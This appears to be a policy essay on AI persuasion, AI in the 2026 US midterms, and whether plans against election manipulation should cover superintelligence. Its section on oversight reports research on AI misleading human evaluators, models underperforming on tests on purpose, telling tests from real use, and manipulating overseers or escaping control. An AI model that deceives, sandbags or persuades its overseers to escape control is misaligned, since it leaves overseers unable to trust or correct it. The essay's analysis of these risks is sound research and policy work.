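In 2026, a team including several of the same researchers compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

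| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
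| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

No individual human persuader outperformed the AI's average by more than chance could explain. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. This makes the result a little less alarming as a guide to what more intelligent systems could do. They might be expected to do far better if the AI had won through deeper insight into people's minds, but an advantage that comes from supplying more claims may be limited by how much people can read and absorb. The experiments don't show where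 that limit is.

The AI could also get people to act. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. After talking with the AI, they gave 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by less than 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, however, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

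People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how inaccurate it was. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of what voters hear would depend heavily on which model a campaign chose and how it set the model up.

### From a paid conversation to an election

None of these experiments measured an election result. The participants had agreed to take a paid survey and talked for 9 to 14 minutes. In a real campaign, most people can end the conversation, and they hear from the other side, their families and the news. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

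A made-up example shows how much reach and timing matter. Suppose 5% of voters each have one conversation with an AI that supports a candidate, it moves each of them 10 points towards that candidate, and a third of the effect remains on polling day. The average shift across all voters is 0.05 × 10 × ⅓, or about 0.17 points. If the same, equally persuasive AI instead talked to half of all voters the day before the election and none of the effect had faded, the average shift would be 5 points. If the other candidate used a similar AI on just as many people, the two effects might largely cancel out.

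A one-point shift on an opinion scale is not the same as a one-percentage-point shift in the vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent. Small average effects could still matter, however. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising moves vote choices by less than one percentage point, and they note that shifts of that size can decide close races.

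The experiments also tested persuasion more than manipulation, which requires deception or concealment. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations, so such manipulation is not just hypothetical. Combining these conversations with a network like the one in Romania could give persuasive AI some of the reach it lacks, although platforms can find and remove coordinated accounts, as TikTok's deletions show.

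### The US midterms of 2026

By the US midterm elections in November 2026, AI content was no longer rare in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. It said the new figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, and another showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI.

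Better detection alone can't explain a rise this large. But the dollar figure measures how much the ads were worth, and campaigns would have spent much of that money on advertising anyway. Attack ads were misleading before AI too, but AI lets a campaign show an opponent doing something that never happened, at almost no cost. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts also worried that voters would start to doubt real footage.

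In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Campaigns noticed, and groups on the left and right began studying the answers chatbots give about candidates. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a tool that tracks those answers and recommends ways to change them.

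This weakens one objection to the experiments, that people won't choose to discuss politics with a machine, since many now do. But looking up a candidate is still very different from having a long conversation with a chatbot set up to change your mind, and those who shape a chatbot's answers can only partly control them. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) lists attempts to feed chatbots false information and AI-assisted attempts to reduce turnout among the new threats in the previous year's elections.

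Foreign operations had become more professional by October 2026, when OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Unlike CopyCop's clumsy articles two years earlier, these stories were good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This shows that the operatives could fool editors, but it doesn't show that the stories changed readers' minds.

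Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not tell when images, audio or video were AI-generated, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asked a chatbot whether a video was real might therefore get a confident wrong answer.

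All these reports predate polling day. They show that AI content had become much more common and that voters and foreign operatives were using AI, but do not estimate its effect on votes.

### The sceptics' case and the problem with 2024

Sceptics think politicians, platforms and public distrust matter more than AI content. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections because changing opinions on a large scale is difficult, campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to persuade, and tailoring messages to individuals helps less than many assume. It also argues that economic circumstances, culture and personal lives shape votes more than AI content does. In the subtitle of a shorter version, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, the same researchers advise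 readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

Weak institutions explain much of what happened in Romania. The University of Portsmouth article attributes Georgescu's rise partly to distrust of government agencies and established parties, and says the annulment deepened that distrust. A network of fake accounts would have had less influence in a country where voters trusted their parties. Platforms matter too. Democracy Reporting International, which monitored six national elections in the EU between 2023 and 2025, found that the big platforms had scaled back their work on authenticity after Trump's re-election. A government that accepted this argument would put money into electoral authorities, local news and platform rules before it bought better deepfake detectors.

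The usual reply, that past effects are a poor guide when AI is improving quickly, is partly right. One of Stockwell's two reasons for the small effect in 2024 was that there was little AI content, which was no longer true of American political advertising by 2026. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters, but the 2026 models beat world champions. A planner who relied on the 2024 counts would be judging older technology than campaigns now use.

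But the reply doesn't show that AI's effect on elections has grown. More persuasive models don't make people easier to reach, and most of the persuasive effect of a conversation fades within a year. Experiments have also largely supported the sceptics' doubts about tailored messages. If the estimates for larger models are right, persuasiveness has improved more slowly than AI's other abilities, so rapid progress in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that elections will soon be at much greater risk.

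Stockwell's other reason, that fakes mostly reach people who already agree with them, could apply less to chatbots. Deepfakes spread among supporters who want to share them, but anyone can open a chatbot, including undecided voters and opponents. In the experiments, opponents' views moved most.

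## The case for including superintelligence in plans against manipulation

Jones and De Vrieze gave few reasons for a shared plan, but other writers have given better ones. Some think an AI able to persuade voters could also persuade the people who oversee it. Others worry about what the owner of the strongest AI could do to a democracy. Still others expect several smaller harms to combine into a catastrophe, or fear that governments will act too late if they wait for proof. But few of these writers had election plans in mind, so even a convincing argument may show only that superintelligence belongs somewhere in security policy.

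### Persuading the people who oversee AI

The argument from continuity runs as follows:

1. An AI that can change a voter's mind can also change the mind of an engineer or official.
2. People keep control of AI partly through engineers and officials, who test systems, approve their release and can shut them down.
3. Persuasion is therefore one route to loss of control, and a plan against persuasive AI already covers part of that problem.

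*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this argument. It summarises research for governments, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including persuasion, deception, evading monitoring and self-copying. It also says that manipulative content could help an AI system escape oversight. But it classifies manipulation mainly as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and discusses them in separate sections of its risks chapter.

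The UK AI Security Institute divides the subject in much the same way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts. Political persuasion comes under societal impacts, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The institute works on both areas, and the persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults were its own study.

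Some experiments support the first premise directly. In one that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 108 people spent half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents, with money at stake. An AI trying to mislead them raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The second experiment is closer to real oversight, because the evaluators did roughly what a safety tester does. People who knew a lot about AI or used it often were just as likely to be deceived as others, so expertise may not help much.

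None of this shows that an AI could talk an engineer out of shutting it down. According to techUK, the UK institute found that some models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but had not caught any doing so intentionally during its testing.

New evidence also suggests that covert persuasion is weak. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. One possible reason for the small covert effect is that everyday chatbot use offers few openings for persuasion.

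An engineer who reviews an AI's work, though, gives it chances to persuade them all day. The AI would also need only one decision, such as permission to use more servers, whereas a political campaign needs a change of mind that lasts until polling day. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, including petition signing, so the influence extends beyond what people say they believe. The field experiment is therefore better evidence about voters than about people who oversee AI.

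A more serious objection is that voters and AI engineers need different protection. Governments protect voters by removing fake accounts, requiring disclosure and correcting false stories. A laboratory protects its engineers' decisions by requiring a second reviewer, monitoring the AI system automatically and limiting what the system can do without permission, none of which an election commission can impose. An AI that was good enough at hacking might also not need to persuade anyone.

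Continuity gives the two groups of officials a reason to share tests of how persuasive models are. It also matters to any manipulation plan that protects ministers and civil servants from covert influence, because the AI systems they consult could start to influence them covertly. This could happen fairly early. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. But the rest of the work on loss of control would stay with the AI institute.

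### Whoever controls the strongest AI

Even a dictator needs other people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders and that officials can question or delay them. Developers might be able to build AI workers for "complete obedience", and a leader who replaced enough soldiers and officials with them could seize or keep power without much human support.

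Davidson adds that very few people might control the best systems. A company could keep them in-house to speed up its own research, or a government could restrict them because they are good at hacking. He is especially worried about progress that comes from better software, because it requires no new chips or data centres and outsiders might not notice it. He thinks that if AI took over AI research, ten years of progress might happen in one. He puts the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" within five years at about 50%.

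The obvious objection is that leading developers have close rivals. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lead is short at today's pace, but if the leader suddenly moved ten times faster and its rivals did not, four to seven months would be worth about three to six years of ordinary progress. The objection is strong if progress stays gradual, but an intelligence explosion of the kind Davidson describes would weaken it. He admits that such an explosion could run into bottlenecks.

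Spreading AI widely might prevent one group from dominating, but it has its own dangers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that free societies depend on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. AGI could upset that balance by letting a government watch and control everyone, or by making private groups so capable that the state lost its authority. A plan that guarded only against concentrated power could make that loss of state authority more likely.

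Democracy could also end without anyone seizing power. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, expect that if AGI were better than people at governing, people would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and eventually choose society's priorities. They compare this to an "absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". Making AGI safe and obedient would not solve the problem, because people might stop using the controls they had. They also object to a few companies pursuing AGI on everyone's behalf, and want the public to decide whether to build it at all.

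Lazar and Pascal discuss this danger alongside election deepfakes and disinformation, which they call more immediate. But the outcome they fear could happen without manipulation, and their remedies, such as democratic oversight of development and a publicly funded alternative to private AI, have little to do with protecting a campaign. Davidson's obedient soldiers are likewise a problem for defence ministries, legislatures and courts.

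Control of public opinion is the part that does belong in a manipulation plan. The owner of a chatbot that half the electorate uses would already have the reach that ordinary campaigns lack. Many plans would miss this threat because they focus on foreign actors, as the EU's work on FIMI does, but the owner might be a domestic company or the government itself. A government is badly placed to write a plan against its own abuse of AI, so an independent election body or parliament would have to be involved. However, the threat doesn't depend on superintelligence, and the stealth experiment suggests that quietly adjusting a chatbot's political slant might achieve less than its owner hoped.

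Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international safety report, has come closest to asking for a joint plan. His late 2024 essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, lists threats to democratic processes, from deepfakes to superhuman persuasion, alongside attacks by hostile states, seizure of power by whoever controls the first superintelligence, and loss of control. He writes that these risks "must be mitigated together".

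Bengio argues that a remedy for one risk can make another worse. For example, racing to build AGI before an adversary does could increase the dangers both to democracy and of losing control of AI. But he also separates the threats because they may need different remedies. His argument supports having the officials responsible for each risk check one another's plans, which is a smaller change than combining the plans.

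### Harms that make each other worse

A catastrophe might not need a superintelligent AI to cause it directly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that several lesser harms could produce one together. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, divides the argument into three claims:

- **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and unemployment.
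- **Interaction:** these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe:** the combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and leave the state less able to act. One emergency can use up the people and money needed for the next, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, which gives them less reason to help stop those harms. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening and what to do about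 it.

The same disinformation does more damage when a city is already in trouble. For example, hackers might use AI to cut off a city's electricity while fake official messages tell residents that the tap water is poisoned. On an ordinary day, the authorities could correct the messages within an hour. During a blackout they might not be able to, and people could be hurt in a rush for bottled water.

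Bales describes three ways a weakened society could reach catastrophe. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands. Competing companies and governments could hand over decisions to AI until nobody was in charge. Or an AI could seize power more easily than it could from a healthy society. He begins by assuming a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. Someone who finds a sudden AI takeover far-fetched could therefore still accept much of the argument.

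He considers a polycrisis plausible enough to study, but he doesn't claim that it is likely or that he has shown a need to act on it. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, which leaves out ways AI might improve cyber defence or help people detect disinformation. Harms can also offset each other, as when a serious accident leads to better regulation. He also acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

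A bigger difficulty for manipulation planning is that interactions between risks don't show that every plan has to cover every risk. Bales's list also includes unemployment, and nobody would put employment policy in an election security plan just because unemployment interacts with disinformation. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Interactions are a reason to consider risks together somewhere in government, perhaps in an exercise like those the UK recommends for its chronic risks.

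Bales offers a better reason to take manipulation seriously in a discussion of catastrophe. If a society's ability to reason and act together is one of its defences against advanced AI, then protecting public debate is part of preventing catastrophe. Read made a similar argument in 2023 for adding democracy to the AI safety summit. A government persuaded by this reasoning might spend more on countering manipulation without mentioning superintelligence in its plan.

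### Acting before there is proof

The argument from lead time depends on comparing how long AI will take to become powerful enough to cause the harm with how long a government needs to prepare. If AI might become that powerful before the government could finish preparing, and clear proof of the danger will come late, the government should start before it has proof.

Bengio writes in an essay for the Aspen Strategy Group that the legal and institutional changes needed to stop anyone from abusing superintelligence "could take years to develop, negotiate and implement". Treaties would also require a reliable way to verify compliance, which did not exist when he wrote. Davidson wants governments to have an international agreement ready before they need to pause development, because they won't have time to negotiate one during a crisis.

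Proof is also likely to come late. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could release a model without discovering a dangerous ability. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. They also noted that the time AI agents could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a judgment like theirs can go out of date before a government finishes consulting on it.

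Forecasts of the time available vary widely. One of the shortest comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in November 2026 gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Davidson's estimate of about 50% within five years is for an intelligence explosion, a more demanding event. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The most sceptical experts they describe think AI will never develop the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control.

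These forecasts can't simply be averaged, because they concern different events. Some earlier ones now look too early. In his 2024 essay, Bengio mentioned that more than 20% of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI before 2027, and 2027 is now less than a month away.

A government can doubt the shortest forecasts and still see a risk in waiting to prepare. Suppose preparation takes four years and the chance of a dangerous breakthrough is the same every year. If the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 50%, there is a 43% chance that it comes before a government that starts today is ready. Waiting two years raises this to 56%. If the five-year chance is only 10%, the same delay still raises the risk, but by much less, from 8% to 12%.

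Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. This is the strongest objection to the argument from lead time, because knowing that preparation takes four years doesn't much help officials who don't know what to prepare. The objection applies most strongly to detailed rules for particular systems, and less to steps that would be useful under many forecasts, such as training staff or agreeing who would take charge in an emergency.

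The argument strongly supports the version of the WFD recommendation that mentions long-term strategic planning. It gives less support to putting superintelligence in a plan that officials rewrite for every election, since work that takes many years could be dropped at each rewrite. But if Legg's forecast is right, minimal AGI will probably exist before the US presidential election of November 2028, which is well within the usual planning period. Officials preparing for that election would then have a practical reason to ask what a campaign or hostile state could do with AGI, though they would still be planning for misuse of a new tool rather than for loss of control.

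### A superintelligence strategy without elections

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as one of the gravest security problems there is but barely discusses elections. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They share Davidson's fear that one actor could gain overwhelming power, as well as the fear that people could lose control, but they compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons.

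Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it, because they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or its creators lost control. They could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, attack its data centres with malware and, if those measures failed, bomb them. Knowing this, countries would hesitate to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already largely exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on inspections and building data centres far from cities.

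They also propose nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which would include making AI chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. They match these three approaches to six threats, including terrorism, AI superweapons and the gradual erosion of human control, but none of the threats involves elections. They also find the term AGI too vague to guide policy and would rather watch for three abilities, which don't include persuasion: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully automated AI research.

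Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss misinformation, in a short passage on political stability. They worry that it leads to bad collective decisions, but also warn that heavy-handed censorship can destroy trust. They propose AI that makes accurate forecasts, which leaders and the public could use to settle what is likely to be true. Such forecasts might help a cabinet decide how to respond to a crisis, but they would do little about a fake recording that appeared the night before a vote.

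Rivals can deter a project only if they know about it, and Davidson's account of software progress helps to show why they might not. A breakthrough that needed no new data centres might be hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage and inspections to find it. The work of deterrence would fall to intelligence agencies, armed forces and diplomats. Many democracies also lack the means to sabotage a superpower's AI project, so they would have to depend on allies for that.

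One of their legal proposals, which would apply to election campaigns, would give AI agents a duty not to state anything they know to be false, even in casual conversation. An AI canvasser under that duty could not invent a scandal about a candidate. It could still leave out inconvenient facts, which the proposal treats separately, or overwhelm a voter with true ones. Supplying a lot of information worked best in the persuasion experiments.

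## The objection that distant risks distract from present harms

The distraction claim, that attention to a distant catastrophe takes attention or resources away from harms AI is already causing, bundles together four claims that need different evidence:

- Warnings about catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. Surveys and experiments can test this.
- Governments and donors spend money and staff time on catastrophe that they would otherwise have spent on present harms. Testing this takes budgets, grant lists and staffing figures.
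- Catastrophe takes up time on the legislative agenda that would otherwise have gone to present harms. The evidence would come from bills, hearings and summits.
- AI companies talk about future catastrophe because it makes them look responsible and helps them avoid rules on what they do now. The evidence would come from what they lobby for and how they spend their own money.

Critics don't always specify whose attention they mean. Mills (2026) takes its title, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, from a complaint made in November 2026 by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He could have meant the attention of voters, journalists or ministers.

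### How the objection developed

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article that examines the editorial, describes such critics as wanting to push the issue aside or into the distant future.

After the Bletchley summit that November, the complaint became more specific. In a report on AI and political communications, Alison Dawson and James Ball warned that the UK government might focus so much on existential risk that it missed the threat to the 2024 elections. Byline Times' *Sunak Focuses on Tiny-Chance of ‘Extinction by Robots’* (2024) reported their warning alongside examples of recent fakes, including audio of Keir Starmer apparently abusing his staff. Dawson and Ball wanted British parties to promise jointly not to make or share misleading AI material. Fakes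 did appear during that year's general election, but they were not proven to have affected the result.

In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It considered such risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It argued that the government should move faster on cyber attacks, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation, with a particular focus on the coming elections.

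The committee supports the critics less clearly than those lines suggest. Much of its complaint was that safety was crowding out commercial opportunity, and it asked for more computing power, better skills and help for university spin-out companies. It also distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk, and by its definition a catastrophe could mean more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. The committee found no agreed warning signs for such an event and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. An AI system that escaped control and killed 2,000 people would fall in this category, so the committee wanted the government to prepare for some kinds of loss of control.

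The committee's forecast is also becoming out of date. Its three-year period ends in early 2027, and one reason for confidence in the longer forecast has weakened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the committee that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. AI agents can now work on their own for much longer than they could then.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against AGI as a priority

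AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published a philosophical version of the objection in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously and want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but they object to treating AGI as the sole focus. They mainly criticize effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

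The critics first challenge technological determinism, the assumption that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. They cite Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI. Once a government accepts this assumption, they argue, it asks how to make superintelligence safe and stops asking what kinds of AI people want and who should develop them. They would treat AGI as one outcome that policy could promote or avoid.

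This is a good criticism of some executives, but planning for a danger doesn't mean assuming that it is inevitable. Governments plan for floods that may never come. Many of the people most afraid of superintelligence want to stop companies from building it, which would be pointless if it were inevitable. A government that wanted to avoid AGI would also need a plan for doing so.

Loi and colleagues next object to false precision. They argue that treating experts' personal judgments about AI catastrophe like observed frequencies hides how little anyone knows. They also suspect that formulas which do this favour dangers with short causal chains, though they admit that this needs more research. Their example of a longer chain starts with human rights violations that erode democracy, after which societies lose the ability to coordinate and cannot deal with existential threats. Loi and colleagues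 think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals.

Critics are right about the probabilities. But officials who leave superintelligence out of a plan are also judging that the risk is low enough to ignore, and they have no better data. The longer chain resembles the arguments of Read and Bales that protecting democracy helps to prevent catastrophe, which suggests that the two concerns support each other.

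The most important charge is about expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survived. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives. That makes the research look 10,000 times more valuable than a health programme certain to save a million people now. Anyone who assumes a large enough future population can make extinction outweigh every present harm, and violations of dignity or rights barely count in the calculation. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method.

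This is a strong objection to setting budgets that way. However, people can worry about superintelligence without being longtermists if they think it may arrive within years. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. But even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, a 0.1% chance of killing about 8 billion living people would mean 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

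Counting only living people also stops extinction from automatically outweighing everything else. A measure that removed a tenth of that 0.1% risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so a measure of equal cost that reliably saved a million would be better. The cap on the UK's impact scores already limits how far extinction can outweigh other risks. Someone who thinks in terms of rights could object, without calculating expected deaths, that a company has no right to expose everyone to a risk of death without their consent.

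The remaining objection is that a focus on extinction only appears neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so politicians who focus on it can avoid harder arguments about who gains and who loses from AI. Loi and colleagues think the mathematics makes this focus seem more neutral while favouring harms that are easy to count. Security planning does have this weakness, since a risk register built largely around deaths and costs will give little weight to pornographic deepfakes of female politicians. AlgorithmWatch develops assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, which could help officials weigh such harms properly, whether or not the register also includes superintelligence.

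### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. The first and third experiments recruited only Americans, while the second recruited 1,500 people in the US and 1,500 in the UK.

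Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

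The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. A P-value measures how surprising a result would be if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted values allow for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
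| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
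| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without consistently lowering their concern about present harms. If anything, most estimates for present harms went up. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

One result suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as May's. The difference may be due to chance, but the experiments also differed in design. Only the May experiment had British participants, and it asked each person to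 rate one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. The paper's title therefore claims slightly more than its results support, whereas in the text Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

The experiments also didn't test an important way distraction could work. The researchers supplied the headlines, but in a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction takes the place of another story, and readers may never see the one about a faked recording. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of coverage. Most importantly, participants could rate every harm a ten, whereas ministries have to divide a fixed budget. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

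### What moves people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, and in each they had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages.

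Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they later signed anything. It also doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off, because a forced choice always ranks some theme last.

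This makes it less likely that talk of extinction is crowding out the public's other concerns about AI, because a weak message has trouble displacing a strong one. It also makes it less likely that voters will demand a plan for superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and advocacy organisations, want governments to reduce catastrophic risk but recommend talking to the public about jobs and children to build support. Campaigners who followed that advice would be drawing attention to present harms in order to reduce distant ones.

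The six themes included inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, but not election manipulation, so officials cannot use the test to judge whether faked candidates would rouse people more than extinction does.

### What AI researchers worry about

Critics can also argue that the debate gives catastrophe more prominence than specialists do. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for University College London and asked them an open question about what worried them most. Of the 3,718 answers they categorised, only 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

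However, the gap depends heavily on which categories are counted together. Alignment and control accounted for another 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these total at most 10.4%, compared with at most 10.7% for misinformation and manipulation combined. The totals are upper limits because an answer could belong to as many as three categories. On this count, researchers worried about advanced AI escaping human control roughly as often as they worried about AI deceiving the public.

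*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier survey that asked for probabilities, gave a very different impression. A majority of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters and note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. But the two sets of answers are compatible, because people can seldom worry about a risk and still think it worth preparing for.

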